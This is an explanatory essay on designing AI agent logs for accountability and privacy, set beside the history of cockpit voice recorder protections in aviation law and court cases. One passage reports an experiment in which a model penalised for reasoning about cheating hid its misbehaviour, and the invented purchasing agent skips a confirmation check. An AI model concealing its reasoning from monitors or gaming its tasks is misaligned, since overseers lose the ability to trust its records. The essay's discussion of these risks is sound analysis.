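# Designing AI agent logs for accountability, candour and privacy

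## What an AI agent log holds and whose candour it can affect

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or placing orders. Usually, a language model reads the task and produces the next action as text. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The person who set the task may see only the final message, even if the agent took dozens of steps to reach it. When one of those steps goes wrong, people consult the agent log, which is the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and related events.

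AI agent logs help people find out why an agent failed. They also contain whatever the agent read while working, including private correspondence, and an employer, regulator or court may later use them against the people whose words they contain. People who expect this may write less or more guardedly, which will make later logs less useful to investigators.

The developer (the company that makes the model or agent), the deployer (the organisation that puts it to work) and the user (the person who gives it tasks) may each hold a different part of the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a complete log would contain: the standing instructions the model receives every time, the user's requests, outside information such as web pages, the model's responses and actions, and its reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards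 an answer or action. The paper also lists timestamps, identifiers (including one for the model version) and records from the surrounding software, because a faulty filter can cause an incident just as the model can.

Some of this material is metadata, which shows that an event happened, when, and by whose authority. The rest is content: what someone said, read or wrote. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, calls agent logs "semi-structured" for this reason. The logging software fixes the form of the metadata in advance, while the content is free text that differs with every task.

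### An invented example

In an invented case, a buyer at a pump factory asks a purchasing agent to reorder valve seals. Her colleague Tomas has written in an email thread that the factory uses 5,000 seals a year and that 500 will do for now. He has also attached a doctor's note to the thread, because he is about to go on leave for surgery. The agent orders 5,000. At €0.90 a seal, the bill is €4,500 instead of €450. Company rules require a supervisor to approve orders above €2,000 before they go through, and she approves this one.

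The log might look like this. Its fields resemble those in *Monitoring*, the documentation for Cowork, a workplace agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This example adds a reasoning trace.

| Entry | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | 09:02:11; user: buyer; 59 characters | "Reorder the valve seals as agreed in the thread with Tomas." |
| 2. Model call | 09:02:12; model name and version | Standing instructions: "Use approved suppliers. Ask for approval above €2,000." |
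| 3. Email read | 09:02:15; tool: mail; succeeded | The thread, with "We use 5,000 a year, but 500 will do for now" and the doctor's note |
| 4. Reasoning trace | 09:02:21; length of text | "Agreed quantity is 5,000. Tomas is away after surgery and cannot confirm. Go ahead." |
| 5. Approval request | 09:02:24; sent to: supervisor | "5,000 valve seals, approved supplier, €4,500" |
| 6. Approval | 09:40:02; user: supervisor; decision: accept | None |
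| 7. Order | 09:40:03; tool: place order; succeeded | Item: valve seal; quantity: 5,000; total: €4,500 |
| 8. Reply | 09:40:06; 41 characters | "I have ordered the valve seals as agreed." |

The metadata column alone shows that the agent read some email, that the supervisor accepted a request and that an order went through. The quantity is in the content of entries 5 and 7. To find the misreading, an investigator has to compare entries 3 and 4, which both mention the surgery of Tomas, who never used the agent. Cutting the doctor's note from entry 3 would still leave the surgery in the reasoning trace in entry 4, where it helps explain why the agent skipped a check with Tomas: he was away.

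Whoever designs this log has to settle four questions: what it records, who may read it, for what purposes, and for how long.

### What the log records

Monitoring tools differ in what they record by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software monitoring, advise toolmakers to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. The log includes the names of the model and the tool, but it includes the arguments of a tool call, such as the quantity in entry 7, only if someone opts in. With the default settings, a factory's log would therefore show that its agent had placed an order, but not how much it had ordered. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring product, that product collects prompts, responses and tool arguments unless the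 customer turns collection off.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, redacts prompts, responses and tool details unless an administrator changes the setting. Even then, the log event that records the model's responses omits its thinking, so Entry 4 would be missing. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Current practice is closer to Claude Code's approach. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs and outputs, but fewer keep reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted.

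Leaving out content does not make a log anonymous. Current versions of Cowork export only metadata by default. For customers who use it through Anthropic accounts, Anthropic says this metadata always includes the user's email address and the paths of any folders the user has connected. The name of a connected folder, such as one named after an illness, would therefore appear in the log even with content export turned off.

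Someone chooses all these settings long before an incident, usually with storage bills and debugging in mind, and those choices determine what people can learn from the log later. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a training exercise for people who handle evidence in litigation, covers several of them in a model essay. A company may keep one request in 100, which is sensible engineering, but then there is a 99% chance that the valve-seal order goes unrecorded. It may store a hash of the prompt (a code computed from the text) instead of the text itself, or record that "the service" answered without recording which version of the model did. Claude Code cuts recorded tool output at 60 KB by default, so the log could lose the line about 500 seals if it came late in a long email thread.

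An approval entry can record exactly when someone accepted a request without showing how carefully they reviewed it. Entry 6 shows that the supervisor accepted the order nearly 38 minutes after the request, but she may have studied it for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds. Claude Code has a tracing feature, off by default, that can record how long the agent waited for a decision, but waiting time is a poor measure of attention. The "user" field may also fail to show who gave an instruction. When staff summon Claude from a shared channel, it works under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to identify the person responsible for the instruction.

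The ComplexDiscovery essay starts from a stronger claim, that a log is the "first draft of its operator's defense". It concedes that engineers who have never thought about a lawsuit make most of a log's design choices. The fictional tutor who questions the claim then objects that "defense" implies a motive. The claim that remains is that a log is a designed artefact, and is evidence of what the agent did only as far as its operator discloses the design. This narrower claim is better because it does not assume that the operator acted in bad faith.

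It also explains why a missing entry is weak evidence that an action did not happen. In August 2025 the site Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) described a gap that Microsoft had closed in the audit records of Copilot, its office assistant. The site's author tested the repair by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, then checking that the audit record still named the file. Before the repair, an investigator who found no file in such a record could not safely conclude that Copilot had read none.

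### Who may read it

Different readers need different parts of the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) distinguishes developers, operators, auditors, users and affected third parties. A developer needs the detailed sequence of steps and errors. An auditor needs to know which permissions and policies applied at the time. An affected third party may need only the action itself, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. One version rarely suits them all, because the full record exposes private information and a summary may omit evidence that a complainant needs. The paper proposes a separate view for each role, with all views tied to the same action identifier.

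In the example, entry 7 and the name of the person who approved it would be enough for the supplier. An engineer repairing the agent needs entries 3 and 4, but not Tomas's surname. Tomas has an interest in knowing who has opened his doctor's note, but he could not find out from the log, because it records what the agent read and not who later read the log.

Access for affected people is also the least developed part of published designs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found clearly visible monitoring traces in 37, and a clearly visible way for anyone to contest an action in one. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and companies may have unpublished procedures, so the figures measure what outsiders can see.

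### For what purposes

The same eight entries can serve at least seven purposes. When debugging, engineers use them to find that the agent confuses yearly consumption with order size, and then fix the error. Safety investigators look more widely at why the approval step failed to catch the error and whether other factories run the same risk. The developer might also use the log to train its next model.

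The other four purposes involve judging someone. The factory may consider disciplining the supervisor who accepted the order. A regulator may check whether the factory supervised its agent as the law requires. If the factory refuses to pay, the supplier may sue and obtain the log through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's relevant records. If someone had planted the figure of 5,000 in the thread to defraud the factory, prosecutors would need entry 3. Evidentiary use is the use of a record as proof in a civil, criminal or disciplinary case. A use restriction is a rule that limits a record to stated purposes, such as safety investigation.

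Organisations create most records for engineering purposes. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems. 74% said that their organisations kept records to monitor or improve performance, and 65% to verify that the system worked or to find faults. Only 18% saw possible re-use of the data as a concern. A log that engineers set up for debugging can therefore be used in a disciplinary hearing without anyone having decided beforehand whether it should be.

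### For how long

The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit logs for 180 days by default. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers have zero data retention, which means the model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions such as legal requirements.

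If the supplier sues four months after the order, the reasoning trace will already have been deleted under a 30-day limit. Microsoft's 180-day records would still exist, but they hold only references to the files and emails that Copilot opened, so someone would have to find the thread itself elsewhere. Keeping everything for years would help the court, but Tomas's medical details would be at risk of leaking for all that time. A legal hold, a duty to keep records that a case or investigation may need, can override the company's chosen retention period.

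Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default initial period, and extending it if an investigation needs them for longer. They would allow a longer initial period for agents that handle riskier work, such as those with access to purchasing accounts. The factory's agent would qualify, so its log, including the copy of the doctor's note, could be kept longer.

### Whose candour may suffer

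Candour here means willingness to say or write openly what one thinks, did or got wrong. A chilling effect occurs when people say, write or record less because they fear how others will use the record. Agent logs could affect the candour of four parties.

Users are the most exposed, because the log begins with their own words. A buyer who knows that her manager can read entry 1 may stop asking the agent questions that reveal gaps in her knowledge, or may move the conversation to a private account that the company does not log.

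Employees who instruct or supervise agents have a further worry, since the log measures their work. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 22 per cent of respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and many described the change as an improvement, such as taking more care with order details. But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described staff making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and reversing them after the audit. The respondents were describing colleagues, and the systems were algorithmic tools in general, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents. Still, the results suggest that the same record can make some people more careful and others more evasive.

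Developers may hold back when they write up failures. An engineer at the company that built the purchasing agent might add to the incident report, "We saw this confusion in testing in March." That sentence would help prevent another wrong order, but it would also help the factory's lawyers. Ezell and colleagues note that developers already have poor incentives to share some of their findings outside the company.

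A model has no job to lose, so candour applies to its reasoning trace only by analogy, but training can change what the trace contains. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating on its tasks could lead it to hide the misbehaviour. If the developer trained the purchasing agent to avoid traces like entry 4, the agent might go on skipping checks without admitting it in later logs. Even without such pressure, traces are imperfect evidence because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what produced its action.

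### The comparison with aircraft recorders

People compare agent logs with aircraft recorders because both run automatically and investigators use them after something goes wrong. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements and control settings, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds. Like agent logs, these records combine technical data with the words of people at work. An aviation rule reserves cockpit recordings for safety investigations, and people have argued for decades about when to allow exceptions.

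## The rule that keeps cockpit voice recordings for safety investigation

A US rule of 26 June 1964 required airlines and other commercial operators to install cockpit voice recorders in large aeroplanes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, lists the rule in a public database of laws on accident records. The recorders came into use in 1966 and kept 30 minutes of sound, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A microphone on the overhead panel, between the two pilots, picks up their conversation and radio calls, along with engine noise, alarms and the clicks of switches.

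The recorder put an open microphone in a workplace where both the employer and the government had power over the people speaking. Pilots at first received only a narrow protection. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use a recording to fine a pilot or to act against a pilot's certificate, the licence to fly. In 1982 Congress stopped federal accident investigators from publishing recordings, and in 2024 it barred airlines from using them to discipline crew.

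### What paragraph 5.12 protects

ICAO's own rule, in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, is broader. The sole aim of an accident investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, and it must stay separate from any proceedings to assign blame. Under paragraph 5.12, the state that investigates an accident must not make certain records available for any purpose other than accident investigation, unless an authority it has designated decides that disclosing or using them "outweighs the likely adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or future ones.

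Cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them, have the strongest protection. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains that it begins when the accident happens, continues after the final report comes out, covers the whole recording and applies no matter who holds it. Other records have protection only while the investigators hold them:

- statements people gave to the investigators
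- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about people in the accident
- air traffic control recordings and their transcripts
- the investigators' analysis and opinions
- the draft of the final report

ICAO deliberately limited this protection so that other inquiries could still go to the original source. For example, a police officer may interview a mechanic who has already spoken to the investigators, but cannot get her earlier statement from them unless the designated authority agrees.

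The manual's main reason for the rule is that people will stop speaking openly to investigators if others can use their words in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings. This is a good reason to protect witness statements but a weaker one for protecting cockpit recordings, because the recorder runs whether or not the pilots want to help an investigator. For recordings, the manual adds that pilots who do not trust the protection may speak less freely to each other during a flight, and that disclosing sound from a workplace can invade the privacy of the crew and their families.

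### How the balancing test works

Under the "unless" clause in paragraph 5.12, known as the balancing test, an authority weighs the need to disclose a protected record against the harm that disclosure may do to investigations. Appendix 2 to Annex 13 requires each state to designate one or more authorities to apply this test.

Suppose that a passenger injured when an aircraft ran off a runway sues the airline. Her lawyers ask the investigators for the cockpit recording, the aircraft's maintenance records and a mechanic's statement. Under ICAO's manual, the request goes through these steps:

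1. **Identify the competing interest.** The passenger wants evidence for a lawsuit, so the interest is the administration of justice, and a court would probably be the authority that decides. A journalist's request under a freedom of information law might go to an administrative body instead. If the aviation regulator wanted the material for safety action, the investigators themselves might decide, provided they were independent of the regulator.
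2. **Check the status of each record.** The cockpit recording and the mechanic's statement are on the list in paragraph 5.12. The maintenance records are not, although a state may choose to protect them too.
3. **Send the request to the original source where possible.** The airline has the maintenance records, and the lawyers can question the mechanic themselves.
4. **Weigh what remains.** The court decides whether the use of the cockpit recording in this lawsuit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and later ones.

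In the last step, a judge has to compare unlike things. The passenger is in the courtroom with a specific need, while the harm from disclosure is that unknown pilots might leave things unsaid in future. The rule compensates by making non-disclosure the default. ICAO also wants the deciding authority to know enough about both interests, and recommends that it record its reasons so that later decisions can draw on them.

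Paragraph 5.12 requires the authority to weigh only harm to investigations against disclosure. The manual discusses privacy and dignity at length, but a pilot's embarrassment alone does not count as such harm.

### Measurements, voices and transcripts

Once an Annex 13 investigation has begun, paragraph 5.12 protects cockpit voice recordings but not the flight data recorder's measurements and control settings. It does protect the investigators' opinions about that data. ICAO treats the same data as sensitive in everyday operations and covers it in other annexes.

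The manual justifies the stronger protection of cockpit sound on the grounds that it is intimate and valuable to investigators. The voice recorder also picks up remarks that have nothing to do with flying. The division between the voice recorder and the flight data recorder loosely resembles the one between content and metadata in an agent log. But flight data can show that a pilot moved the wrong lever, which may harm that pilot more than anything on the voice recording. In the log of the pump factory's purchasing agent, the quantity of valve seals ordered counts as content, yet it is more like a control setting than a conversation.

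Paragraph 5.12.5 of Annex 13 also requires states to keep the audio from the public. In their final report, investigators may print only the parts of the transcript that matter to the analysis. The public can therefore read that a pilot misheard an instruction without hearing the pilot's voice in the last minute of a flight. Readers of the transcript lose some information, such as hesitation or a tone of alarm, which investigators have to describe in words if it matters.

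ICAO's manual does not protect publicly broadcast radio calls to air traffic control, because anyone could have heard them, but it regards conversations inside a control facility as highly sensitive. Protection here depends as much on whether the speakers could reasonably think they were talking in private as on what they said.

### From Annex 13 to national law

Paragraph 5.12 sets obligations for states, and it takes effect mostly through national law. The United States has implemented it by limiting both the publication of recordings and their use in lawsuits.

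Section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, from publicly releasing any part of a cockpit recording. But the Board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. It does so at its public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when it places most of the other factual reports in the public file. American law thus gives the public a right to the relevant passages, whereas Annex 13 only permits investigators to publish them.

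Section 1154 of the U.S. Code governs lawsuits. It starts by barring parties from using discovery to obtain the recording or any unpublished part of the transcript. A judge can make an exception for the recording, but must first review it in private and decide that:

- the published transcript, together with anything the party has already obtained, does not give that party enough information for a fair trial; and
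- the party needs the recording in order to have one.

A judge who allows access must order that the recording be used only in that case and shared only with people who need it for the case. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must keep it under seal. The judge may turn to unpublished parts of the transcript only if the recording is unavailable.

The American test therefore differs from ICAO's in that the judge asks what one party needs for a fair trial and does not have to estimate how pilots might behave in future. ICAO's manual allows a legislature to do the balancing once, for a whole category of records, and write the result into law. This makes the judge's question easier to answer, but the answer no longer depends on how much a particular disclosure would harm safety.

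Section 1154 also bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages over the accidents they describe. That bar goes back to a 1958 statute, so American law separated safety investigation from compensation claims before airliners had to carry voice recorders.

In the European Union, Article 14 of Regulation 996/2010 reserves cockpit recordings and their transcripts, witness statements and draft reports for safety investigation. Courts, or another authority designated by national law, may release them if the benefits outweigh the effect on that investigation or future ones, and may release only what is strictly necessary. This balancing test follows Annex 13 more closely than the American fair-trial test does. Article 14 also restricts the use of flight data recordings, which paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 does not protect.

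Many states have no such law. Desjardin (2020), in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*, reported worldwide results from ICAO's safety audits. In October 2020, implementation was 48.91% for the audit question on whether a state's primary legislation prevents the disclosure of cockpit recordings to the public or for purposes other than investigation. It was 42.39% for a related question on whether states keep safety and judicial investigations separate while ensuring that they cooperate. These figures measure whether states have the required arrangements, so they may overstate how well recordings are protected in practice. They are also six years old, and some states may have changed their laws since.

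Even states with a law may not all protect the same recordings. ICAO has not defined "cockpit voice recordings", as the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) complained in *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023). Most states take the phrase to mean recordings from installed equipment, so a video on a pilot's phone may not be protected. IFALPA wants the rule to cover any recording of the cockpit or the people in it, whatever device made it.

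### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

A cockpit voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and, once its memory is full, records over the oldest sound. American rules raised the minimum recording length from 30 minutes to two hours. In a crash that cuts the power, the recorder stops and the last two hours survive. After a near miss, the aircraft usually keeps flying and the recorder keeps recording. Unless the crew switch it off after landing, the conversation that investigators want may soon be overwritten.

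In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where other airliners were waiting. It descended to about 100 feet and passed over some of them before climbing away. The NTSB learned of the event 46 hours later, and by then the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the approach. Investigators still identified serious safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of how the pilots had made their decisions or what they thought they were seeing.

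In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for new aircraft and, by January 2024, for existing aircraft required to carry both a voice and a data recorder. It had found 33 other events with overwritten recordings. In a letter to the Department of Transportation, the NTSB (2024) listed another 14 investigations that had lost recordings since the recommendation. Seven concerned runway incursions in 2023, when an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway without authority. The latest of the 14 concerned Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which lost cabin pressure near Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, when a hole opened in its side. The recording would have helped investigators understand what happened in the cockpit afterwards, including the alarms, the opening of the cockpit door, and the pilots' difficulty in communicating with the cabin crew and air traffic control.

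By then, European rules and an ICAO standard required 25-hour recorders on aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, but the United States had no such requirement. ICAO's standard applied only to commercial transport. In December 2023, the FAA proposed a similar requirement only for newly built aircraft, including lighter ones.

#### The dispute over existing aircraft

The NTSB objected that aircraft can serve for more than 40 years, so investigators would keep losing recordings for decades. The FAA objected to the cost of replacing recorders in existing aircraft. A new aircraft needs a recorder anyway, and the longer model adds at most about $5,200 to its price. An existing aircraft needs a new unit, which the FAA assumed would cost $25,000. In its 2026 rule, the FAA put the total for 23,273 aircraft at about $582 million before installation.

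Much of the disagreement was about which aircraft to count. The NTSB had counted about 13,500, because its recommendation left out many smaller aircraft. At the FAA's price, covering those 13,500 would cost about $340 million. The NTSB also argued that airlines could swap the units during routine maintenance. The FAA accepted this for modern aircraft but expected some older ones to need extra work.

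Congress settled the question for airlines before the FAA finished its rule. *Public Law 118–63* (2024), which became law on 16 May 2024, requires 25-hour recorders on newly built airline aircraft after one year and on existing ones after six. It also covers large transport aircraft outside airline service. The FAA's own rule followed on 2 February 2026 and extended the requirement to other new aircraft. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators dated 10 August 2026, gives these dates:

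| Aircraft | Deadline for a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| Airline aircraft, and transport aircraft with 30 or more seats, built on or after 16 May 2025 | Already in force |
| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats, built on or after 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 |
| Other lighter aircraft built on or after 2 February 2029 | 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airline aircraft, and existing transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | 16 May 2030 |

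The 2027 and 2029 dates apply only to aircraft that already have to carry a voice recorder. Existing business jets with few seats can keep their two-hour recorders, and many airliners can keep theirs until 2030, so recordings will continue to be lost. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* records that, after a 2024 investigation at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, the Board again asked for longer recordings because the relevant audio had been lost.

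#### The pilots' objection

The same change meant that a recorder would hold more than twelve times as much of pilots' conversation. The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal, and 37 commenters raised privacy. Several unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the Teamsters, feared that recordings would reach people with no right to them. Some commenters pointed out that a 25-hour recorder would also hold audio from earlier flights unconnected with the incident. The Independent Pilots Association warned that other countries were using recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

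The FAA replied that its own promise covers recordings of any length, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing one or passing it to unauthorised people. This was a good answer to fears about the FAA, but it did little for pilots worried about their employers. The FAA also said that it could not control what owners did with recordings in their possession, and that pilots should raise the matter with the owners.

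The 2024 law had already addressed part of that worry, because its section requiring longer recordings also bars the FAA and covered operators from using them in disciplinary proceedings against flight crew. The ban does not apply to operators outside the law's definition, such as a company that flies only small business jets.

In *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, proposed recording only the flight in progress, because every extra hour of recording exposes crews to more misuse. It also wanted ICAO to delete the balancing test from paragraph 5.12, so that no authority could release a cockpit recording for anything except accident or incident investigation.

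Recording only the current flight would protect earlier conversations, but it would have lost the recordings in the cases that started the dispute. The FAA described incidents on the first flight of the day that nobody reported until the aircraft had made several more flights. Even a 25-hour recorder would have kept the San Francisco recording through the 46-hour delay only if the aircraft had been powered up for no more than about 25 of those hours. Faster reporting, or a duty to save the recording after certain events, would help without recording more of anyone's working day.

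### Does the rule rest on evidence, fairness or a bargain?

ICAO's wording bases the rule on a prediction that people will say less, and investigators will learn less, if authorities disclose these records. The manual describes this as something that "may" happen. The commenters who told the FAA that crews might censor themselves, including the Teamsters, were also describing a fear rather than a measured change.

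The prediction is plausible but hard to test. Pilots have to read checklists and answer the radio, so they cannot fly an airliner in silence, but fear might suppress optional remarks, such as a junior pilot's half-formed doubt about the approach. A recording cannot show which remarks pilots held back. Researchers could compare cockpit talk in countries with and without protection, since about half of the world lacked the law in 2020. But they would have to listen to recordings of many ordinary flights, and pilots would object for the same reasons they want protection.

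The argument from fairness does not depend on such evidence. Pilots cannot do their job without being near the microphone, and airlines installed it to help investigate accidents. Using it to search for grounds to dismiss someone takes advantage of their lack of choice. Fairness also explains why Annex 13 is stricter about sound than about transcripts, and why a dead pilot's recording deserves care even though there is no future speech to protect. It is a weaker reason for withholding a recording from an injured passenger who cannot prove her case without it, because she is owed fairness too. The American judge's private review is a reasonable answer to that conflict because it can give her the evidence without making the recording public.

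The history looks most like a bargain that the parties have kept revising. Pilots work while being recorded, and in return the authorities limit what anyone may do with the recordings. Congress made this exchange explicit in 2024, when it lengthened the recordings and banned their disciplinary use in the same section of a law. The pilots' federation also wants written agreements between pilots' associations and airlines or authorities, backed by legislation. On this view, breaking the terms is wrong even if pilots go on talking as before. The argument would apply to AI agents only where someone had set the terms before the logging began, so it would not cover an employer that collects its staff's prompts first and decides later who may read them.

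A bargain between pilots and the state does not bind passengers or their families, who never agreed to it. Congress can also change its terms. The 2024 law requires the FAA to write a further rule on recordings by 16 May 2027. That rule must, as far as practicable, limit use of the recordings to federal agencies and foreign accident investigators, and it must allow their use for criminal investigation, among other purposes.

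## When courts and the public got the recordings

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 lets an authority release a cockpit recording if the need for it outweighs the likely harm to investigations. Since the 1990s, police, prosecutors, coroners and companies facing passengers' lawsuits have gone to court to obtain recordings. Pilots' unions usually opposed these requests, often with accident investigators' support, but lost more often than they won.

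### New Zealand and Ansett Flight 703

On 9 June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand turboprop with 21 people on board flew into a hillside about 16 km east of Palmerston North airport. The captain was flying the approach in poor weather while the first officer tried to lower part of the landing gear by hand. Three passengers and a flight attendant died. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) listed another 14 people as seriously injured.

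The police wanted the voice recording, its transcript and the flight data to help decide whether anyone had committed manslaughter. TAIC refused to release the voice recording, so the police relied on ordinary search warrant law. The pilots' association went to court to stop them. It also tried to stop TAIC from printing extracts of the transcript in its accident report.

In December 1996 the High Court held that a judge could issue a warrant for the recording, but first had to consider Annex 13 and public interest immunity, a rule that keeps evidence out of court when disclosing it would harm the public. Six months later, the Court of Appeal removed both conditions in *New Zealand Air Line Pilots' Association Inc. v Attorney-General* (1997). It held that paragraph 5.12 did not bind states in international law and that Parliament had never made it part of New Zealand law. The statute on warrants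 did not require a judge to weigh the public interest, and the court refused to add that requirement. The court also allowed TAIC to print the extracts.

New Zealand belonged to ICAO, but its judges did not have to apply ICAO's balancing test when they issued a warrant. The police therefore got the recording without any court having to consider whether its release would harm later investigations.

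TAIC published its report on 4 July 1997. According to Flight International, the report mostly blamed the pilots, who had continued the approach while the landing gear distracted them. It also found that Ansett had not made sure its pilots knew about a recurring fault in the gear.

Prosecutors later charged the captain with four counts of manslaughter and three of unlawfully injuring passengers. FlightGlobal reported that their case rested partly on the voice recording, and that the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, objected. A lower court ruled the recording inadmissible. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in April 2001, less than three weeks before the trial was due to start, according to *Cockpit voice recording to be used as evidence in pilot's manslaughter trail* (2001), a news story reposted on a pilots' forum. The captain was acquitted on every charge.

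By then Parliament had changed the law, voting in September 1999 to stop prosecutors from using cockpit recordings as evidence against pilots. The president of the main US pilots' union, Duane Woerth, welcomed the vote in a statement that the news site Scoop published as *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit Move*. He said pilots had agreed to the recorders on the understanding that they were only for accident investigation. He also pointed out that pilots could still be prosecuted using other evidence. The new law did not keep the recording out of the Ansett captain's trial.

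It is now an offence in New Zealand to disclose a cockpit recording, except for an accident investigation or by order of the High Court. TAIC's *Request for CVR Flight TE901* (2019), a letter to a newspaper, cited this law in refusing to release a recording from an Air New Zealand airliner that had crashed in Antarctica 40 years earlier. However, in a case summarised by the District Court of New Zealand (2019), a judge held that the law did not protect a student's own cockpit recordings, and treated them as a witness's footage.

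### Did pilots switch off their recorders in protest?

There is poor evidence that pilots disabled recorders because of the 1997 ruling. If they did, it would be the most direct evidence that releasing recordings harms investigations.

Flight International reported after the ruling that some international pilots had said they intended to turn off their recorders in New Zealand airspace. Twenty-five years later, Canada's accident investigators told the Supreme Court of Canada that New Zealand crews may have disabled recorders in response to a court ruling. Neither account names an airline or a flight, or gives the number of recorders turned off.

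New Zealand's airline pilots had made a similar threat in 1985, when an American court wanted the tape from a flight on which turbulence over Christchurch had hurt a passenger's back. They threatened to disconnect all flight recorders if the court got it, according to *Pilots object to tapes being released*, a news report in the digital newspaper archive Papers Past. Their union said they would be satisfied if an American accident inspector interpreted the data for the court.

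TAIC also recommended that Ansett New Zealand renegotiate its pilots' contract to remove a condition meant to stop the airline from installing cockpit voice recorders. This is better evidence than the threats, because the pilots had actually obtained a limit on recording. But nothing in the recommendation links the condition to the 1997 ruling or any other disclosure.

Threatening to switch off recorders is also a way to bargain, and the pilots got their new law two years after the ruling. Investigators could test whether anyone carried out the threat by comparing how often they found recorders disabled before and after June 1997. A clear increase would be evidence of protest, but it would not show whether pilots with working recorders had begun to say less.

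### Canada: two crashes and one test

Canadian law makes every cockpit recording privileged, so nobody has to produce it in legal proceedings unless a court or coroner orders it. Before deciding, the judge must examine the recording in private and hear from the Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The judge can then order its release if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the importance of the privilege. The law also bars any use of the recording to discipline a pilot.

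On 2 August 2005 an Air France jet landed at Toronto in a severe thunderstorm, ran off the runway into a ravine and caught fire. Everyone survived, some with serious injuries. The passengers sued several parties, including NAV Canada, which runs air traffic control. Air France and its insurers sued NAV Canada separately. NAV Canada blamed the pilots and asked for the cockpit voice recording.

The Board objected that releasing the recording would make pilots trust its investigators less and tell them less. The judge, George Strathy, listened to the recording and found nothing personal or disturbing. One pilot agreed to its release, and the other took no position. Strathy released it for use in the litigation only.

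The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld his order in *Société Air France v. NAV Canada* (2010). The Board had argued that NAV Canada should have to show that withholding the recording would cause a miscarriage of justice, but the court said the law set no such condition. The court also agreed that the Board's warning about candour was speculation. The Board had offered no evidence, for example, that earlier disclosure orders had made pilots less cooperative.

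#### The Halifax crash

In the next case, the pilots opposed releasing the recording. In March 2015 an Air Canada flight from Toronto struck the ground while trying to land at Halifax in a snowstorm, and a number of people were hurt. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others. Airbus asked for the recording because the pilots, when lawyers questioned them, could not remember important parts of the approach. They did not know whether they had received weather updates, or whether they had discussed another runway or airport after hearing that visibility had fallen.

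A judge in Nova Scotia listened to the recording and ordered its release under strict conditions. The Board appealed twice and lost both times. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the second appeal, *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), by seven votes to two.

The majority said the recording was to be withheld by default. A party who wanted it had to show that it was necessary as well as relevant, and had to try other sources first, for instance by using the Board's report to refresh the pilots' memories. Gaps in testimony are normal, so the judge had to ask how much each one mattered to the case. Here the missing information concerned the cause of the crash, and the Nova Scotia judge had found that only the recording could supply it.

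The majority accepted that pilots might speak less freely if they expected courts to release recordings more routinely, but warned against giving this too much weight. It quoted an earlier judgment in which the court doubted whether a small chance of disclosure would measurably affect how openly people talk. The majority thought pilots might feel less inhibited if they knew courts released recordings only when clearly necessary. A judge could also cut irrelevant passages, limit who heard the rest and order the recording destroyed after the case, as the Nova Scotia judge had done.

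The majority gave no weight to the argument that pilots might erase or disable recorders. It called the idea that professional pilots would deliberately endanger aircraft "implausible and undocumented", and said that a threat to break the law could not justify a legal privilege. The second reason would hold even if the New Zealand evidence were much stronger.

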